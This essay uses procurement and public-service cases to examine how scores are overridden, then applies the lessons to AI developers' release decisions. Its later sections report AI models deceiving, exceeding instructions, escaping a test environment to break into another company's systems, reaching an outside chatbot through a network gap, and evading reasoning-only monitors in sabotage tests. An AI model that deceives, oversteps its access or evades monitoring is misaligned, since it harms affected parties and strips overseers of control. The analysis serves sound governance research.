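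The changes were visible in the scoring software's log, which recorded the date and time of each entry and which scores the experts had marked as complete. The NDA argued that the software sometimes marked unfinished scores as complete by default. Fraser decided to trust the log unless an expert had evidence that a particular entry was wrong. EnergySolutions obtained the entries through its lawsuit and brought a further claim based on them.

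Earlier checks had not raised concerns. The NDA's internal auditor sat in on scoring meetings and compared the agreed scores with those in the software. Government reviewers rated the project green or amber-green, meaning that success looked likely or probable. But Fraser noted that none of them would have compared the bids with the scoring criteria in the way the court did. They were checking whether the NDA had followed a procedure, so they could miss a score that was plainly wrong.

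Many of the faults in the case were ordinary mistakes, perhaps because the experts were short of time and still doing their normal jobs. The handling of the minimum requirements comes much closer to judgment laundering. The result depended on whether Cavendish Fluor had passed them. The experts at first thought it had not, yet the NDA presented the final scores as the agreed view of three independent experts. This doesn't show that officials set out to favour Cavendish Fluor, and they may have wanted above all to avoid the legal trouble of disqualifying a bidder. If so, the plan failed badly, and the law firm CMS's *Mitigating the risk of procurement challenge* treats the case as a warning that scoring defensively can itself provoke a challenge.

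In 2017 the NDA agreed to pay nearly £100 million to settle claims by the two companies that had lost the bidding. It also ended its contract with Cavendish Fluor nine years early.

### Children's heart surgery in England

Secrecy can do harm even if nobody has changed a score. Between 1984 and 1995, more children than expected died after heart surgery in Bristol, and a public inquiry recommended concentrating the work in fewer hospitals. A national review began in 2008. An expert panel led by Sir Ian Kennedy, who had chaired the Bristol inquiry, scored each surgical centre against service standards. A joint committee of the NHS bodies that then paid for local care drew on those results when it scored combinations of centres on quality, access and other criteria. In July 2012 it chose seven centres and decided to end children's heart surgery in Leeds, in Leicester and at the Royal Brompton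 Hospital in London.

During the public consultation, people could see the total that Kennedy's panel had given each centre, but not the sub-scores that made it up. Councillors from Yorkshire asked for the sub-scores and did not get them. Save Our Surgery, a charity in Leeds, took the committee to court. In March 2013 Mrs Justice Nicola Davies quashed the decision, ruling that the consultation had been unfair because supporters of the Leeds centre could not make a properly focused case for it without the sub-scores.

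A total score is hard to contest without its sub-scores. The centres disagreed, for example, about how to judge whether related services were on the same site. If assessors had marked Leeds down because they misunderstood where one of its services was, only a sub-score would have shown which part of the assessment to check.

The health secretary had also asked for advice from the Independent Reconfiguration Panel, which examines disputed changes to NHS services. Its members visited all ten centres and heard more than 25 days of evidence. In *Advice on Safe and Sustainable Proposals for Children’s Congenital Heart Services* (2013), the panel accepted that the centres differed and that it was right to score options on quality. But Kennedy's scores were not originally meant for comparing centres, and the panel found "no logic or evidence" to explain how the committee had turned them into quality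 scores for its options. The committee had also changed its scoring system and added options, and the public learned of this only at the meeting where the committee made its decision.

The reviewers agreed that these problems had damaged the committee's credibility and contributed to a belief that it had partly decided the outcome in advance. They did not find that it had done so.

They found a different kind of fault in the access criterion. The committee treated access as the least important criterion, and people often justified this by saying that 88% of patients would travel to a surgical centre only once. That figure was wrong because the analysis behind it missed almost half of the procedures and used ten years of data to describe a 16-year childhood. The related assessment of health effects counted only surgery, although about 35% of the patients treated at the centres would come for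 interventional cardiology, a separate kind of heart treatment.

A low weight for access might still have been right, since many parents would travel a long way for better care. But the committee had justified this value judgment with a factual claim, and once that claim failed, the judgment needed another justification. The Independent Reconfiguration Panel also heard that some families would have to travel further for care that was no better. Published death rates after surgery were about 2% or less at every centre, and the reviewers received no conclusive evidence of significant differences in results when they asked for it.

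The clearest fault here is secrecy. The evidence doesn't establish laundering, because nobody showed that other reasonable sub-scores would have changed which centres won. An earlier case also gives reason for some caution in judging the committee's motives. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Royal Brompton's NHS trust persuaded a judge in 2011 that the consultation had treated its research unfairly, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling and rejected a claim of bias.

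In June 2013 the health secretary accepted that the plans could not go ahead in their existing form. NHS England's *The new Congenital Heart Disease review* (2013) announced a new process that would cover adults as well as children. The Independent Reconfiguration Panel had recommended reviewing them together because the same surgeons treat both groups.

### Choosing against the scores

Decision makers can also leave the scores unchanged but not follow them. In 1986 the US Department of Energy had to recommend three sites for detailed study as a possible underground repository for the country's most radioactive waste. It compared five candidates using multiattribute utility analysis, a form of weighted scoring that also accounts for uncertainty. The department's technical specialists judged how each site would perform on long-term safety, deaths among workers and the public, effects on the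 environment and local communities, and cost. Its managers decided how much weight each criterion should get.

| Rank in the analysis | Site | Rock | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Volcanic tuff | Yes |
| 2 | Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | No |
| 3 | Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | Yes |
| 4 | Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | No |
| 5 | Hanford, Washington | Basalt | Yes |

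The department passed over the second-ranked site and recommended the one that had come last. It explained that the ranking assessed each site separately, whereas it needed a good set of three with a variety of rock types. This argument is reasonable, because if the department had studied three salt sites and then found a serious problem with salt, it would have had no site left. But it explains the choice of Hanford much better than the choice of Deaf Smith County over Richton Dome, since both were salt sites and Richton Dome had ranked higher.

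The department overrode the ranking fairly openly. It published the analysis in the same month as its recommendation, without a court or auditor forcing it to, so people in Washington State could see that Hanford had finished last and challenge the reasons for choosing it anyway. The three-way comparison never took place, because in December 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain.

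The Australian government was much less open about its community sport grants. In 2018 and 2019 it awarded A$100 million to local clubs and councils for facilities such as changing rooms and pitches. A government agency, Sport Australia, scored the applications on published criteria, giving the most weight to community participation. The sport minister, Bridget McKenzie, made the final decisions.

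The Australian National Audit Office reported in January 2020 that the minister's staff had run their own assessment alongside Sport Australia's, using considerations that were not in the published criteria. The awards focused on marginal seats that the governing coalition held and other seats it hoped to win at the 2019 election. Sport Australia had not endorsed 41% of the projects approved in the first of three rounds, and this share rose to 73% in the third.

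The affair began when a candidate for the governing party, who was not a member of parliament, presented a giant cheque to a bowling club in a seat she was trying to win. An opposition politician asked the auditor-general to investigate. The auditors could demand internal government documents, including spreadsheets from the minister's office that listed projects by electorate and party.

McKenzie resigned in February 2020 because the head of the prime minister's department found that she had not declared her membership of a gun club that received a grant. He also concluded that politics had not been the main factor in her decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the audit.

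The minister could decline to follow the scores, so no one needed to falsify them. Ministers can have good reasons to overrule officials, for instance if the highest-scoring projects are all in wealthy suburbs, but they have to state those reasons. Clubs had spent weeks writing applications to fit the published criteria, which gave no indication that their electorate would matter. The override became laundering because the merit scores made the programme look like a neutral competition while a different process decided many of the awards.

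### Radioactive waste policy after 2003

Britain's policy on radioactive waste is a more encouraging example. In 1997 the government refused permission for an underground laboratory near Sellafield, in north-west England, which the industry body Nirex had wanted as a step towards a disposal site. Nirex had drawn up a list of possible sites in the 1980s and kept it secret until 2005. Few people outside the industry trusted how Nirex had made its choice.

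In 2003 ministers appointed a new Committee on Radioactive Waste Management and told it to start again with the broader question of what to do with the waste, rather than where to put it. The committee began with a long list that included burying waste in ice sheets and firing it into space. It dropped the hopeless options using criteria it had published and then compared several kinds of long-term storage and underground disposal.

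The committee used multicriteria analysis for that comparison. Technical specialists scored the options on matters such as safety, security, cost and the burden on future generations. Committee members then set the weights after hearing from panels of citizens and from interested groups. The committee also recalculated the results under different weights, and deep disposal generally stayed ahead of storage. As a separate check, members discussed the options as a whole without using the formula. In July 2006 they recommended deep disposal, with secure storage until a site was ready, and the government accepted the recommendation in October.

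In 2005 one of the committee's scientific members was dismissed and another resigned, and both complained that the committee made too little use of scientific expertise. Nobody can know what a committee would have recommended without multicriteria analysis, and many experts abroad already favoured deep disposal. The main evidence that the method helped is that the committee reached a clear recommendation after the previous attempt had collapsed, and that people could follow its reasoning.

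It also had an easier task than the NDA or the heart surgery committee. It was choosing between methods, so no town or company stood to lose directly when members set the weights. Finding a site has been much harder. In January 2013 Cumbria County Council voted to withdraw from the search, which stopped the process in the only area still taking part.

### What made misuse detectable

The most useful evidence in the Magnox case was the scoring software's dated record, which officials could not easily alter. A final score of 4 looks the same whether three experts agreed on it at once or changed it from a 1 after a private conversation. The software recorded the earlier score and the time of the change but not the reasons, so the court had to reconstruct them from witnesses who had often forgotten. Requiring a written reason for every change would have protected honest evaluators as well as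 exposing dishonest ones.

Sub-scores let someone who knows the subject find a specific mistake. EnergySolutions knew its own bid well enough to recognise that a 1 should have been a 5. The Leeds surgeons could have found mistakes in their own centre's scores in the same way. Publishing everything may not be possible when bids contain commercial secrets, but the Magnox court showed confidential documents to a small group of lawyers and named employees.

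Somebody also needs the power to obtain records that officials would rather withhold, and the authority to act on what those records show. Courts and national auditors can obtain the records, but only the court could award damages or quash a decision. The Australian auditors depended on parliament and the press to act on their findings. The NDA's internal auditor and the government's project reviewers had access but looked at the wrong things. Any outside reviewer of an AI developer could do the same.

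The last requirement for scrutiny is a person with a reason to complain. EnergySolutions had spent about £10 million on its bid and expected to earn about £100 million in fees, so years of litigation made financial sense. A bowling club that is refused a grant for new changing rooms has no such incentive. The Australian grants came under scrutiny because a politician happened to notice a photograph of a cheque.

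These cases can't show how common misuse is, because they include only the misuse that was exposed. Ten exposed cases could mean 20 in total if half come to light, or 1,000 if only 1% do. Exposed cases also tend to involve large sums, narrow margins and angry losers, so they may not resemble the rest. To estimate the true rate, auditors would have to pick at random from all completed decisions and compare the final scores with the original records.

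## From a risk score to a decision to deploy

The Australian sport minister had the final say, so she could reject Sport Australia's scores. Executives at AI companies can likewise reject the results of their own safety tests. Grove and Meehl knew of no study of how well people use this power, but economists have since studied overrides at firms and courts that recorded the score, the decision and the outcome.

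### When overruling a score helps

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. In an early version of the paper, based on 131 locations, they found that workers stayed about 15% longer once a firm used the test. Managers could still hire against its recommendation. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires.

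If managers had mostly been acting on useful information that the test missed, those who overruled it often should have done better than the others. The result suggests that they were mostly adding bias or mistakes. But time in the job is a narrow measure of a good hire, and some managers may have knowingly chosen a fast worker who would soon leave. The comparison between managers also can't show that any particular override was wrong.

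Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found much the same among judges who set bail. They used records from October 2016 to March 2020 from an American city that gave judges a risk score and a release recommendation for each defendant. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of those did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

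A court can only benefit from this if it knows who its good judges are, which takes a long record of overrides and outcomes. Even a long record is incomplete, because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody can see whether that person would have misbehaved if released. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate those outcomes statistically. An AI company has the same problem when it shelves a model, because it never finds out whether the model would have caused harm.

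Overrides can also correct a faulty score. At a child maltreatment hotline, a technical glitch caused a new tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022) used the glitch to test whether staff noticed the errors. Staff decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments overall after it was introduced, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had the details of each call, so they could recognise a score that didn't fit. This is similar to Meehl's broken-leg example, in which a person knows a plain fact that the formula has missed.

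A score can also change a decision by changing who gets the blame. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. An executive who releases a model after a finding of "below threshold" can likewise point to the finding if the model causes harm, so the finding may encourage a release that the executive would not have defended without it.

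For AI releases, the direction of an override matters as much as how often people get it right. Suppose that delaying a safe model costs D, releasing a dangerous one costs H, and q is the chance that the model is dangerous. Holding the model back is the better choice when

qH > (1 − q)D

or, rearranged, when q is greater than D / (D + H). If H is 99 times D, the company should hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A reviewer who blocks 100 models that had passed their tests, and is right about only five of them, avoids losses of 495D at a cost of 95D. A reviewer who releases models that had failed must be right more than 99% of the time to do any good. A policy that treats both kinds of override alike therefore asks too little of the second reviewer.

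### How three developers decide

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. The company's own standard is the *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets Californian and European rules. The second has a much lower starting point for severe harm than the first: more than 50 deaths, rather than thousands, or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The process has five main steps:

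1. Staff work out how a model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation or loss of control.
2. They run automated tests and compare the results with performance levels that the company fixed in advance.
3. They consider further evidence, such as attacks by human experts, and judge whether the model has reached a threshold. In some cases where they could not rule this out, they have treated the model as having reached it.
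4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection.
5. OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board OpenAI calls the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, neither of which bans release. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

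Under the 2026 framework, if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". Deployment depends on this rule, but OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable risk. Its thresholds for cyberattacks are fairly concrete. For example, the highest tier covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. But most of the tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory", and OpenAI has not yet set any for manipulation.

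Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the change visible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

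There is now also a dispute about who the advisers are. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can't settle the question from a written procedure, because it names the role and not the people doing the work.

Anthropic puts more weight on a written argument and publishes reports on its models' risks. Google DeepMind looks for critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before an external launch.

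| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff assess | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Capabilities, safeguards and the argument that risk is low | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| Main test for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | A strong argument against a significant increase in risk | An adequate safety case and an acceptable level of risk |
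| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and, for some reports, METR | Safety staff |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | An internal governance body |

At all three companies, the people who make the final decision work for the company that wants to sell the model. No regulator in California or the European Union has to approve a release first.

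### Why developers avoid weighted sums

Thresholds avoid two problems with a weighted total. A weighted total would let a high score for coding offset the ability to help build a biological weapon, and developers have no record of past catastrophes from which to fit the weights.

But separate thresholds for each risk don't limit the combined risk. Suppose a company will accept up to a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of four areas. A model with a 0.9% chance in every area passes, although its overall risk is about 3.5% if the four are independent (1 − 0.991⁴). A much safer model, with a 1.1% chance in one area and none in the others, fails. A limit on total risk would fix this, but only if the company could estimate the probabilities.

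Discretion can take account of all this, but it makes the decision harder to repeat or trace, and it hides trade-offs that a weighted sum would show. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is an example. In documents quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), the company described the model as a significant jump in cyber capability and as harder to monitor than earlier models in ordinary tests. In some sabotage tests, it evaded monitors more often than earlier models had when the monitors saw only its reasoning. It rarely evaded monitors that could see everything it did.

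The last result is a sensible reason to release the model, provided OpenAI uses the stronger kind of monitor. But the company still had to decide how much visibility to give up for a more capable model. It didn't publish how it weighed one against the other, so outsiders can examine the test results but can't work out how much worse those results would have had to be to stop the release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the Critical threshold

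On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. People had expected the model to work much better without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), so these faults concerned one of its main selling points.

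Some standard clearly constrained this decision, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell which one. The thresholds in both OpenAI policies mainly describe what a model can do, and neither policy sets a maximum rate of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra may have missed a mark that the company had set in advance, or executives may have looked at the results and disliked them. Either would be a legitimate reason to stop, but only a mark set in advance would show what the next model has to achieve.

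OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after that announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception, but readers would need GPT-6.1's results on the same tests to see whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 did not. OpenAI promises in its policy to publish assessments when a model launches, so a rejected model's results can go unpublished. The bail data have a similar gap, because outcomes exist only for defendants who were released. OpenAI could publish the rejected model's results beside its successor's with little effort.

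The earlier GPT-6 Astra is a clearer test of a published threshold. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated two days later, and the model went on sale that month. The threshold did not stop the release, and the policy did not require it to, but it did add delay and expense. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and introduced new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to its computing costs. The monitoring samples every token, a small piece of text that the model produces, and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

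Thresholds had failed in a more basic way that summer. In July, an OpenAI research model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't running the new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If safeguards depend on estimated capability, underestimating a model also removes the safeguards that would protect against that mistake. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, on models above a certain general level of ability.

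### Staged reviews and safety cases

The model that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a check just before launch could not have caught it. In November, OpenAI described safety reviews that start earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside customers. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

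OpenAI's main protection changes as a model moves from research to release. During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on the model's good behaviour, so it cuts training off from the internet and monitors everything. Staff then test the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of real programming work, before employees use it outside that isolated environment, where it can reach the company's source code and internal messages. Before a public release, staff run more tests, and outside experts examine the most capable models.

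Some of these commitments are easy to check in principle. After a stop order, OpenAI's control system must halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, which an inspector could time. The review is harder to check. OpenAI will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short, but people inside the company decide whether it does. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, but OpenAI does not promise that it always will.

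On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. A better risk score would not have helped much, because the human decision was the slow step.

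OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases eight days after that incident. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can't reach the internet during training", then lists the evidence for the claim and the assumptions behind it. A single fact can refute such an argument. The message to the chatbot would have disproved the claim, whereas in a weighted total it might have lowered the security score by a few points while good results elsewhere kept the total high.

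A safety case also requires its authors to explain how the pieces of evidence fit together. Two tests that rely on the same monitor don't provide two independent reasons to trust the model, and this is easier to see in a written argument than in two green cells. But somebody still has to decide whether the argument is strong enough, and its authors usually work for the developer. They may search hard for evidence that the model is safe and stop looking once they have enough. A company can counter this by assigning another team to refute the case and rewarding that team when it succeeds.

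OpenAI accepts that safety cases are still an "aspirational north star" and are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Developers would then have to argue for safety earlier, when stopping would cost them less because they would not yet have a finished product to sell.

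### Why METR agreed with Anthropic's rating

Anthropic began publishing reports on the risk of its models acting against human wishes in October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company was publishing a 186-page report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

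METR examined that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

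The reason for the agreement matters more than the rating. If the risk is low because of strong safeguards, a more capable model may also be safe behind them. But if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do serious damage, the rating may not hold for the next release. A rating of "low" doesn't distinguish between these cases, and neither would a score of 2 out of 5.

It is hard to say whether the rating constrained Anthropic. The increase from "very low" to "low" shows that its staff were willing to publish an unwelcome change, but "low" is still an acceptable rating, and nobody outside the company can test it because it has no probability attached. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

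### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must define risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for error. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

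That last rule may apply to GPT-6 Astra. Astra has met OpenAI's definition of Critical capability, which closely matches the highest cyber tier in the company's 2026 framework. If Astra has also reached that tier, OpenAI would need to write a new one above it. This requirement is useful because a company whose model has passed every listed limit would otherwise have no stated point at which it would stop.

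According to TensorFeed's summary, California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and use the assessments to decide whether to release a model. They must follow the framework and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

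Neither the code nor the Californian law specifies how much risk is acceptable, so a company can set a high limit and comply with it. The Californian law does penalize publishing one standard and applying another, which is close to judgment laundering. It would be much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to stop at a stated test result than that it failed to exercise holistic judgment, so companies have another legal reason to keep their policies vague.

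The two sets of rules have already changed what OpenAI documents. For each model, it must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. Recording the conditions is the more valuable requirement. If OpenAI had to record that a release was safe "as long as the model can't evade full monitoring", a later test showing such evasion would oblige it to reconsider the decision.

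### Four safeguards, tested on these cases

A fixed threshold works best when the company can measure the capability and has agreed what it will do if a model reaches the threshold. The Critical finding on GPT-6 Astra had a practical effect because it led to expensive monitoring. Thresholds could not help with the July escape, because OpenAI misjudged the model, or with the deception in GPT-6.1, because no published threshold covered it. Some thresholds also need so much interpretation that they barely limit anyone. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, equals giving every researcher an extra, highly capable research engineer. Reasonable people could disagree widely about whether that has happened.

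METR notes that xAI and Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, rely on numerical benchmark results much more than most developers do. Outsiders can easily check a benchmark score, and executives have little room to reinterpret it. But the score may stop tracking the danger, and then a company can follow its rule while the risk grows.

Logging overrides could reveal patterns that are hard to see in individual decisions. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the written justification for a model takes that advice into account. But OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing how often its leadership rejects the advice, or in which direction. Suppose a log showed that executives had overruled eight of ten recommendations to delay and none of 20 recommendations to release. Each decision might look reasonable alone, but the pattern would suggest that they give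 weight to advice mainly when it suits them.

A company makes too few major releases for such a log to show who is usually right. But it makes thousands of smaller decisions, such as whether to block a suspicious action or suspend an account. Records of those decisions could show, as the bail data did, which reviewers add information when they overrule a score. The company could then give those reviewers more discretion.

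The timing of published changes is a weak point. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. But only two days separated its confirmation that Astra was Critical from the date on the system card. A company could loosen a criterion, release a model under the new one and explain the change four weeks later without breaking this promise. Publishing the change before the first release that depends on it would prevent this. Urgent changes that make the rule stricter could be exempt. Precommitment seems to reduce people's bias towards what they already believe, but only if they can't revise the commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

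Outside assessors have the best record in these cases. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It received access on 26 October and found within days that an early version, with the external filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with all the planned safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the finding concerned a second line of defence.

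SecureBio influenced the product and was free to publish what had gone wrong. But it delivered its final report only four days before the launch and published its account 15 days after. The perfect final result also calls for some caution, because once a developer knows which test a model has failed, it can train the model to pass that test without fixing the general problem. Questions the developer had never seen would give better evidence.

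A reviewer's access to the evidence matters separately from what is published. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text and could say where the evidence was thin. It reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report and promised to publish an update if later changes affected its opinions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted text, but that statement at least limits what it could contain.

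Assessors depend on developers for access, and a company can choose not to invite a harsh critic back. Public rules could reduce that dependence. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one to create a system for independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors. Whether the bills help will depend on who chooses and pays the assessor. Official standing may not be enough, since the NDA's reviewers had it and still missed the altered scores.

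### The case for discretion

The strongest evidence for discretion is the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had no published limit for deception, so a company that mechanically applied its published thresholds might have released the model. Someone had to notice that the behaviour was unacceptable and have the authority to act. The same was true of the model that reached a chatbot through a gap in the network settings, since a list of criteria written a year earlier is unlikely to have mentioned it.

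Old rules can also do harm by drawing attention to outdated risks. OpenAI wrote most of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and concluded in August 2026 that it no longer fitted the systems it was building. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is reasonable when risks change every few months, but a company that wanted to avoid being held to any fixed requirement would say the same thing.

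These arguments support letting decision-makers be stricter than the rule much more than they support letting them be looser. A company could let any senior safety official delay a release for reasons that no criterion covers, but require executives to publish their reasons before releasing a model against a threshold or their advisers' recommendation. This policy would reflect the unequal harm of wrongly delaying a model and wrongly releasing one, and it would have allowed OpenAI to stop GPT-6.1 as it did.

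Excessive caution can also do harm. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them, and a long delay may leave them exposed to attackers with other tools. Developers can instead limit access to certain users. OpenAI already restricts some of its strongest cyber capabilities to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak, so the people with the best case for access can have it while the company gathers evidence about wider access.
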